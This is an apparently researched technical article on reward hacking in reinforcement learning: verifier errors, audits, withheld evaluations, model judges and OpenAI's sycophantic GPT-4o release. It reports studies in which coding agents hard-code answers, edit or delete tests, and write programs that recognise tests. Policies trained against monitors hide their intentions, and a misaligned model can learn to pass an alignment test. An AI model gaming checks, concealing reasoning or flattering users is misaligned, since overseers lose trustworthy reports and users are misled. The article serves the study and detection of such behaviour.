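A run with accepted errors has the same training record as a matching run without them, so any alarm that uses only the record must go off equally often in both. If it catches 80% of runs with errors, it also goes off in 80% of the matching runs without any. Longer training or more queries to the same verifier won't help, because the records will still match.

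Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any way of dividing the accepted responses into correct answers and errors, the opposite division fits the record equally well. For example, a monitor that labels a program as correct or wrong gives the same label for the second and third teams, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. If the monitor guesses at random, its error probabilities for the two teams add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

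A developer might hope to reduce errors without identifying each one. Moya and colleagues call an update "selective control" if it makes accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. Suppose an update makes programs that return the lower value rarer and programs that return the average more common. This is selective control for the second team, but for the third team it makes correct programs rarer and errors more common. No method that uses only the training record can guarantee selective control for both teams.

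They illustrate this by scoring the same training runs, in a small simulated task, under two opposite definitions of correctness. The runs varied the strength of gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues used to steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward. Without regularisation, every recorded update met the standard under one definition and none did under the other. At the highest strength tested, none met it under the first definition, and on average fewer than 25% did under the second. Regularisation therefore improved the results under one definition and worsened them under the other. This doesn't contradict the gains that Ackermann and colleagues found, since a method can work well on particular tasks without being guaranteed to work under every definition of correctness.

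### When reward rises and correctness falls

Let p be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 80% to 90% while q rises from 10% to 33%, this share falls from 72% to 60%. With p at 90%, q would have to be at most 20% to keep the share from falling below 72%.

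Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for an idealised form of training that follows the gradient of the acceptance rate in very small steps. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of the accepted responses. The right side is the correctness gained from accepting more responses. A developer can measure p and its rate of change, but not q.

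They also work out when q grows. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that group more common. With H for accepted errors, G for correct responses and N for rejected ones, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so errors contribute more to the gradient when they are more common among accepted responses. The first term is positive if whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, training might teach the policy to write shorter programs because long ones often fail the tests. If the accepted errors are shorter still, training will favour them most.

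In simulations with an initial acceptance rate of two-thirds, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%. When Moya and colleagues kept the starting value at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, correctness fell early in one version and never fell in another. A developer who knew only the initial share of errors therefore could not predict the outcome.

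### Why a KL reading doesn't help

The KL divergence is 0.42 nats for all three teams because it depends only on how often the policy and the reference policy give each response. Accepted errors rose from 25% to 30% of all programs for the second team and from 25% to 60% for the third, so the KL divergence does not measure how much they rose.

A KL reading limits how much the rate of accepted errors can have changed. The earlier limit for rewards between 0 and 1 also applies to this rate, so at 0.42 nats the rate can have risen or fallen by at most 46 percentage points. A small KL divergence is therefore reassuring if the reference policy makes few accepted errors, but the developers need other evidence to know that it does.

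The penalty coefficient β gives a weaker limit. Moya and colleagues show that if idealised training starts from the reference policy, the divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. With p₀ at 50% and β at 0.02, the limit is 25 nats, which would allow any change in the error rate.

A penalty can also bring back errors that training had removed, as it did in Li and colleagues' multiplication task. Moya and colleagues show the same effect in a small example with a related penalty, which pulls the ratio between two accepted responses back towards its reference value.

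### The assumption behind the proofs

These results assume that developers know nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, so any accepted response could be right or wrong. They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but this matters less. Dropping that assumption only adds possible definitions of correctness, and the matching pairs used in the proofs remain among them.

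Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved an earlier result of the same kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They imagine a household robot that receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking a cake is. Every possible true reward has a counterpart, with high and low values swapped, that could have produced the same observations through a different fault. If any fault is possible, the worst-case loss of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by adding assumptions, for instance that the designers have made sure the reward is accurate in certain situations, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory.

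People do find hacks by reading training logs, because they know more than the verifier does. Someone who sees a program stop before the tests can run knows that nobody wanted such a program, even if the verifier accepted it. A language model reading the same log may also be able to detect the error, using information from its own training. This background knowledge is additional evidence about correctness, and Moya and colleagues say their proofs no longer apply once such evidence rules out the alternatives. Reading logs is therefore worthwhile, but it reveals only errors the reader can recognise. Someone who didn't know what the second team needed could read every program and still not know which were wrong.

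Knowing how a verifier makes mistakes can help in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verdicts as noisy, with one error rate for wrong answers and another for correct ones, and uses these rates to correct training. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones at random. If it accepts 90% of responses, then 87.5% must be correct, since 87.5% plus a fifth of the remaining 12.5% is 90%.

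This calculation works only if the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which are triggered by a feature of the response, such as a keyword or its layout. Only systematic errors have a trigger that a policy can learn. In the middle-value task, the second team's verifier accepts every program that returns the lower value, so its error rate can change during training as the policy writes such programs more or less often.

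Developers can also test the verifier directly. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes editing an answer to change its meaning and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the developers have found an accepted error without asking a person to judge the case. The extra verdict is useful only because the developers already know that the edit makes the answer wrong.

### What audits add

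In an audit, someone checks whether a response is correct, independently of the verifier. Each audit rules out every definition of correctness that disagrees with its result. If the second team audits one program that returns the lower value and finds it wrong, the team knows that its verifier accepts errors.

Auditing a random sample of accepted responses can also put an upper bound on how common errors are. If a share e of accepted responses is wrong, n independent random audits find no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 5% and n is 60, this probability is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

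| Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Chance that 60 audits find no error | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.7% | 299 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| One third | Almost zero | 8 |

The second team could therefore discover its problem with a handful of audits. Rare errors take many more audits to detect. Even if a team finds none in 60 audits, the error rate could still be nearly 5%, which would mean almost 50,000 errors in a million accepted responses.

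Measuring the error rate takes more audits than finding one error. A team that found three errors in 60 audits would estimate the rate at 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. This estimate also applies only to the policy that produced the sample. In the simulations where correctness rose and then fell, an audit early in training would not have predicted the later decline.

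### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change how the policy learns. Their method, projected audit correction, adds an adjustment to each training step:

1. Auditors check each accepted response with a fixed probability. If they check one in four, each error they find counts four times, to stand in on average for those they didn't check.
2. The training code uses these errors to estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more likely.
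3. It removes the part of this change that would also raise or lower the overall acceptance rate. This step is the projection.
4. It moves the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains.

Suppressing errors can also suppress correct responses because both depend on the same parameters. The projection addresses this by removing the correction's immediate effect on the acceptance rate, so any immediate reduction in accepted errors must come with an equal increase in correct responses.

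The correction also has to outweigh the push towards errors from ordinary training. If ∇p is the gradient of the acceptance rate, ∇p_H the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, and λ the strength of the correction, then accepted errors fall and correct responses rise when

λ · ‖projected ∇p_H‖² > ∇p_H · ∇p

This guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every error the policy makes. Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors point the correction in roughly the right direction. But the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of error that have no chance of being audited. Auditing very few responses also gives each detected error a large weight, so the correction can vary widely from one step to the next.

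They also prove a limit on the share of errors over a longer period. If the pressure towards errors never exceeds D and the correction always has at least a certain effectiveness κ, then after time t

q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−λκt) + [D/(4λκ)] · (1 − e^(−λκt))

The effect of the initial share fades, but constant pressure from the verifier can leave some errors. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the share approaches 5%.

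Without the projection and with λ = 1, the method reduces to training the policy on true correctness, as estimated from the audits. Acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so subtracting the gradient for accepted errors leaves the gradient for correct responses.

### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so a correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake in the other 10 digits. Copying the hint therefore earned full reward for a wrong answer.

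Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using 320 responses in each run. The table shows averages over five runs, measured on separate test prompts:

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
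|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction with projection | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction without projection | One in four | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Correction with projection | One in four | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

After training with GRPO alone, the model copied the hint almost every time. A developer who compared only acceptance rates would have ranked this policy slightly above the one trained with full auditing and projection, although it was correct 2.2% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the audited policy. A second mixture of fine-tuning examples gave the same pattern.

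Audits made a very large difference, and auditing one accepted response in four gave most of the benefit. With projection, this took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

The projection mattered less. It helped the model learn faster, but by the end of training the simpler correction did about as well. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a small set of validation prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without.

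This was an easy test for audits. Every audit label was right, and the model could make the same error, copying the hint, on every prompt, so each audited example gave information about many others. A verifier with many unrelated flaws would probably require more audits. The corrections were also strong, because the training code made each one at least as large as the ordinary update. The experiment shows that a little information about correctness can reverse reward hacking in a small model, but it doesn't show how many audits a large model would need on realistic tasks.

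### Training on a test

Once developers use audit results to correct training, those results are no longer a withheld evaluation. Training on perfect labels would not harm the policy, but auditors make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit. Developers therefore need other audits, kept out of training, to judge the trained policy.

In an example from a 2025 discussion among alignment researchers, developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its designers intend, but only one idea in ten works. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass without making it aligned.

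The developers could keep the test out of training, throw away any model that fails, and train a new one using another idea chosen at random. Out of 100 models, 10 would be aligned and 9 of those would pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 would also pass. So 50% of the models that pass would be aligned. This figure follows from Bayes' rule and the assumptions of the example.

Alternatively, they could add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. A misaligned model can then learn to pass without becoming aligned, since that takes only a small change. Almost every model would pass, and perhaps only 10% of them would be aligned, the same as with no test. This figure is an argued estimate that has not been proved. It depends on what training changes to avoid the penalty, and the example's author acknowledges that mathematics alone doesn't settle this.

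Rejecting a model that fails a withheld test doesn't change how the others learn, but penalising failures during training rewards any change that leads to a pass. In the middle-value task, the second team could withhold one list with an even number of items and use it to see which programs return the average of the two middle values. If it adds the list to the training tests instead, the policy may learn to return that average, or it may learn to recognise that list.

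### Objections to keeping the test out

The 50% figure depends on attempts being independent, but ideas from the same research community may well fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with 20% of the ideas working, or very hard, with none working. On average, 10% still work. If the developers keep training until a model passes, that model has a 69% chance of being aligned in the easy case and no chance in the hard one, which averages to about 35% instead of 50%. Repeated failures should therefore make developers less confident in all their ideas.

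Passing a weak test is also little evidence that a model is aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence if their errors are independent, but they may all miss the same misaligned models.

Rejecting models is also expensive. Only 18% pass in the original example, so developers would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. A company that can afford only one large training run can't use this method and may care more about improving its chances on the first attempt.

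Some tests may therefore be more useful in training. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

(odds before the test) × (chance that an aligned model passes) / (chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training on a test usually makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it can also increase the share of models that are aligned before the test. Suppose it raised that share from 10% to 60% while making every model pass. A pass would then give no evidence of alignment, yet 60% of the resulting models would be aligned, compared with 50% if the test were used only to reject models that fail. This is most plausible early in training, if a model is still too weak to fake good behaviour and what it learns at that stage persists. It is less plausible for a test that a model can easily get around.

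Developers could also use failures to learn which ideas don't work, instead of picking the next idea at random. This is more efficient, but it lets the test influence what they train next.

Experiments could partly answer how much less useful a test becomes when developers train on it. In one proposed experiment, researchers would train a model against only one of several methods for detecting misaligned behaviour. They would then measure how much the behaviour decreases and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains.

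## How withheld evaluations are built and what they catch

A withheld evaluation can reveal over-optimisation only if its errors differ from those of the proxy reward. If both favour long answers, both scores go up as the answers get longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends several checks on a trained model, including held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The main kinds of evaluation keep different things out of training:

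| Evaluation | What developers keep out of training | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human judgement | New ratings of the policy's responses | Time and money | Errors that raters don't notice |
| Second preference model | Half of the human comparisons | Less data for the reward model | Biases common to both halves |
| Hidden test cases | Some of the tests | Less feedback for the policy | Shortcuts that work on the whole test suite |
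| Impossible tasks | Tasks whose tests contradict the instructions | Building and checking the tasks | How often the model cheats on ordinary tasks |
| Model judge | The judge's verdicts on transcripts | Checking false alarms | Hacks with a plausible excuse |
| Reasoning text | Any reward or penalty on the reasoning | No direct control over the reasoning | Hacks the model doesn't write about |

### Fresh human judgement

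The most direct method is to save copies of the policy at several points in training and ask people to compare the copies' responses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe this as the rigorous approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses, then had crowdworkers compare copies from different stages of reinforcement learning.

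These comparisons can test the reward model's predictions. If two responses differ by Δ points, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so a gain of 2 points should give a win rate of about 88% against the starting policy. If people prefer the new responses only 75% of the time, the real gain is about 1.1 points, and the other 0.9 comes from errors in the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that training improved their assistants considerably, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

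Human judgement is expensive. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Doing this for 10 copies of the policy would take about 24,000, more than half the 44,000 comparisons used to train the reward model in one of the Anthropic experiments.

New ratings also contain the raters' old mistakes. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Despite instructions that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A policy that learned to invent links would probably also score well in a new evaluation by the same crowdworkers. To catch this error, developers would need raters with the time and instructions to follow the links.

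### A second preference model

Bai and colleagues also tried a method that needed fewer resources, the split-data experiment mentioned earlier. They trained one preference model (their term for a reward model) on half of the comparisons and used it to supply the reward. They trained another on the other half and used it only to score the resulting policies. A growing gap between the two scores indicates that the policy is exploiting the first model.

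One set of experiments used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model. In another, each policy was trained against a preference model of its own size. Withheld preference models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. In all cases, scores from the training and withheld preference models agreed early in training and later diverged. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

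Training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually at most about 0.1 points, a difference that changes the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Because it had so little effect, these results show what a split-data test can detect with almost no help from a KL penalty.

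*Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the comparison with best-of-n and reported little difference between the two models on Anthropic's data until n, the number of responses per prompt, was large. On SHP, another collection of human preferences, a clear gap appeared at about four responses. The number of responses that is safe for one dataset may therefore be too large for another.

#### Errors that both models share

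The gap between two preference models measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose true reward has a variance of 1, and each model's error also has a variance of 1. Assume that all of these quantities are normally distributed and that the errors are independent of true reward. If developers select responses that score 2 points above average on the first model, true reward rises by 1 point on average. The second model's score depends on how much of the error variance the two models share:

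| Error variance shared by the models | Rise on the first model | Rise on the second model | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| All | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row the two models agree perfectly, although half of the apparent improvement is false. Bai and colleagues warn that their two models may have correlated failures. Both learned from the same crowdworkers, so both could have learned to favour responses with invented links.

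One of their test questions shows another error that the preference models might share. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other reply gives a detailed explanation with mistakes in it. The preference models scored the detailed reply much higher. Unfamiliar writing may have contributed to the error, because people wrote both replies and the models had trained only on text from language models. A model trained on the other half of the data would also have seen only text from language models.

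Splitting the data may reduce quality only slightly. Aouad and colleagues fitted a rule in which the highest achievable gold score is proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that rule holds, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the highest achievable score by about 3%. The method's greater weakness is that it misses errors both models share. Developers can reduce these errors by using different raters or different instructions for the second model, rather than a random half of the same comparisons.

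### Hidden test cases

In programming tasks, developers can reward the policy for passing some tests and keep others hidden for evaluation. A program that hard-codes the expected answers to the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, to study how well this works. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. The agents had 10 minutes per problem and could read, edit and run everything else, including the visible tests and the script that checked them.

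Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the checker rejected some valid answers or contained incorrect tests. Gabor and colleagues analysed these separately. They also distinguished reward hacking from heuristic solutions, which use a partial method that fails on some inputs. For example, a program might search thoroughly when the input is small and always print 0 when it is large.

The table shows results for three commercial coding agents. All the rows except the last cover the 145 unambiguous problems:

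| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect attempt | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hard-coded answers, ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

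Clear reward hacking was rare on the unambiguous problems. It was much more common on the ambiguous ones, where hard-coding was sometimes almost the only way to pass. Nine problems are too few, though, for precise comparisons between agents. In further tests with a common set of tools, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a notably high rate on unambiguous problems, and later Anthropic reasoning models hacked less. Gabor and colleagues caution that newer models also solve more of the problems, so they may now hack on harder tasks instead.

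Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions from the three agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were false alarms because they were honest attempts. Three of them were too slow, one missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

#### Shortcuts that pass both sets

Of the 30 heuristics Claude Code submitted, 24 failed the visible tests. The hidden tests caught only three of the other six. The remaining three, each submitted for a different unambiguous problem, passed both sets of tests.

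Gabor and colleagues attribute the misses to poorly distributed tests. Hidden tests drawn at random from a suite have the same gaps as the visible ones. In the middle-value task from the previous section, every test used a list with an odd number of items, so hiding some of those tests would never reveal how a program handles a list with an even number of items. A suite may also include too few cases that expose a shortcut. A program that is correct on 90% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing 10 independent tests.

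Hidden tests are more useful when someone writes them separately to cover cases the visible suite leaves out. But they don't reveal dishonest attempts that fail. Most of Claude Code's hard-coding on unambiguous problems didn't pass even the visible tests, so a developer who examined only successful programs would have missed it.

These experiments tested finished products rather than policies during training, so they show how well hidden tests identify hacks but not how the rate of hacking changes as optimisation continues.

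### Tasks that can be passed only by cheating

With ordinary hidden tests, someone still has to decide whether a failure was dishonest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this judgement by making honest success impossible. They told agents to follow written instructions but changed the programming tests to contradict them, so any submission that passes the tests must have broken the instructions.

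ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing coding tasks in two ways. In the first, a language model alters the expected result of one test, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the correct answer is 4. In the second, it adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that the two tests contradict each other. The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in software projects, and each task comes in both versions. The researchers removed any SWE-bench task that the original repair or the unchanged program could still pass.

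GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test but on only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Some agents edited the tests, although the prompt prohibited it. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test or counted how often the test called a function, so that the same input could produce two different answers. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text. A monitor that looked only for edited test files would have missed the other methods.

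The rate of cheating depended heavily on the set-up:

| Task and model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, o3 | Stricter instructions | Over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 | Option to stop and ask for a person | 54% | 9% |
| SWE-bench, o3 | Option to stop and ask for a person | 49% | 12% |

All four rows use contradictory tests. The stricter prompt told the model to stop and explain any faulty test instead of writing code to pass it. A developer comparing versions of a policy on these tasks would have to keep the prompt and tools fixed, because changing them could affect the results more than further training would.

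Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding all the tests from the agents. This reduced cheating almost to zero but made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped the agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that recognised individual tests.

Impossible tasks give an unusually clear measure of willingness to cheat, but they don't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. Gabor and colleagues also question whether every violation is bad, since an agent that corrects an obviously faulty test may be doing what a programmer would want. Such edits still count as failures to follow instructions because the prompt forbade them. But they are less worrying than writing a program that disguises its errors.

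### Model judges reading transcripts

Evaluators can use a language model to judge from a transcript whether the policy cheated. This costs much less than human review and can catch hacks that pass every test.

Judges worked well on the contest problems in *EvilGenie*. On the unambiguous ones, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, while GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. But the submissions from Codex and Claude Code contained only 12 confirmed hacks, and the researchers did not read every submission that passed all their checks, so the best judges can't be ranked with confidence.

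Zhong and colleagues could measure missed cases more reliably because every passing submission on an impossible task was cheating. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench. On the larger software tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed case, an agent's program used an outdated setting to pass a faulty test, and the agent described this as preserving compatibility with older software. The judge accepted this explanation, even though the task was to stop using that setting.

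#### A wider test of judges

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples from eleven public datasets to test judges on more kinds of reward hacking. The full collection has 92,761 entries in six categories, from padding answers to altering the code that calculates the reward. Their main experiment used 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. The judges saw the task and the response but were not told the source dataset or what kind of hack to expect.

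The table gives results for the five judges that covered all six datasets. AUC here measures how well a judge ranks hacks above honest responses:

| Judge | AUC | Honest responses flagged | Accuracy on long tool-use tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
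| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four judges with the highest AUC were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. These datasets contain the tasks most like those of coding agents. Quan and colleagues note that the datasets also differ in length, labelling and types of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

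When hacking is rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks, and a judge catches 90% of them while flagging 2.2% of honest transcripts. It flags 90 hacks and about 218 honest transcripts, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. The benchmark contains a much higher share of hacks, so its accuracy figures overstate how often an alarm would be right when hacks are this rare. Developers can have people read the flagged transcripts, which is still much less work than reading all of them.

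Training a judge on known hacks doesn't reliably solve these problems. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each in turn. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Fine-tuning can therefore make a judge worse at recognising a kind of hack that its training data didn't include.

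### Reasoning as a withheld signal

A model's written reasoning may reveal a hack that isn't visible in its final answer. For example, the model may write that it has recognised a test, then submit a program that looks ordinary. Reasoning is a withheld signal if no grader uses it to calculate rewards or penalties. Training then gives the policy no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

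Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read the agent's reasoning detected hacks in coding tasks better than one that saw only the agent's actions. A weaker model could sometimes monitor a stronger one. Once training used the monitor's verdicts, however, policies could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it faithful. In UK AISI's experiments, described earlier, a KL penalty on all tokens made reasoning less faithful even though the tests checked only the final code. The same parameters also produce both the reasoning and the answers, so training on answers can indirectly change the reasoning. A claim that graders don't see the reasoning is therefore useful evidence that the reasoning will expose hacks, but not a guarantee.

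The *RH-Detect* experiments also compared judges with and without access to the reasoning:

| Judge | AUC, whole transcript | AUC, reasoning removed | AUC, reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |

Qwen3.5-4B judged a larger set of transcripts than the other two judges, so its scores aren't directly comparable with theirs. Seeing the policy's reasoning helped Qwen 3.5 Flash slightly but made Qwen3.5-4B worse, perhaps because a weaker judge is easier to mislead or distract. No judge did well when it saw only the reasoning, so a monitor should see what the policy did as well as its explanation.

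Other methods use signals that the policy doesn't put into words. Wang and colleagues describe one that uses a model's internal activations to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token as the model writes. It doesn't depend on honest written reasoning, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators often can't use it.

### Choosing β, a checkpoint and a stopping point

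Developers can use withheld results to help decide how much to optimise. They can train policies with several values of β and keep the one that does best on the withheld evaluation. Within a single run, they can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and choose among them in the same way. They can also stop a run when the proxy reward is still rising but the withheld score has clearly started to fall.

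These decisions don't require many checkpoints if true reward follows Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning. If k is the policy's distance (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by the distance at which the gold score peaks, the law implies that the gold score is k(1 − ln k) times its peak. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice that divergence loses about 8%. If developers save a checkpoint each time the divergence doubles, one will score within 2% of the peak, provided the run goes past it.

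The evaluation must still be precise enough to distinguish real changes from noise. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate quality, so the winner's final score should come from a new evaluation.

An earlier checkpoint or a higher β helps only if the policy was better when it was closer to its reference. If the withheld evaluation reveals an error that was already common in the reference policy, repairing the reward or the training data will probably work better. The evaluation should therefore record what went wrong as well as an overall score.

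### Where a reward component stops helping

Many rewards combine several scores, such as one for relevance and one for fluency. Each score can become misleading above some level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for the level at which each score stops predicting the withheld evaluation well, then train the policy not to exceed it.

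*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes a simple way to find the reward level beyond which further reward stops helping, when there is only one reward model. The researchers trained policies without a KL penalty and compared the reward with a gold model's scores to locate that level. They repeated this several times and chose the most conservative result.

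When a reward has several components, testing each one separately can give the wrong level at which it stops helping. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between components significantly affected these levels. For example, if two components both favour longer answers, increasing one also increases the other, and together they can make answers too long even if neither would alone.

Their method uses constrained reinforcement learning, which aims for a target level of each component instead of the highest possible total. A typical version has three steps:

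1. The developers set a target for each component, based on where it stops helping.
2. The training code raises the weight of any component whose average is below its target, and lowers the weight of any component whose average is above it.
3. The policy trains on the weighted sum while staying as close as possible to its reference.

With a single component, the ideal policy has the same form as under a KL penalty, with the weight in place of 1/β, but developers set a target for the reward instead of choosing β directly. In the earlier worked example, the good answer is most common when the average proxy reward is about 1. If the hack unexpectedly scores 4 points instead of 2, its share is 99% with β fixed at 0.3, but only 11% with the average reward held at 1.01, because a few high-scoring hacks are enough to reach the target.

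Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraining the components improved performance on their evaluations. Finding the targets through preliminary runs can take a lot of computing time, so they also developed a method that searches for them during a single run. This method uses the evaluation to guide training, so developers need a separate evaluation to judge the final policy.

### The GPT-4o release

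The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows what can happen when evaluations disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the reward based on users' ratings was only one of several changes in the update, and that each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

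The offline evaluations that looked good covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting flattery of ordinary users.

The favourable reactions from test users came from an A/B test, which compared a small group's reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. But the company's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a more sycophantic model can score better on both the reward and the test. The test involved new conversations, but it probably shared an important bias with the training signal.

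The clearest warning came from expert testers who felt that something was off, although they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable measurements, and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

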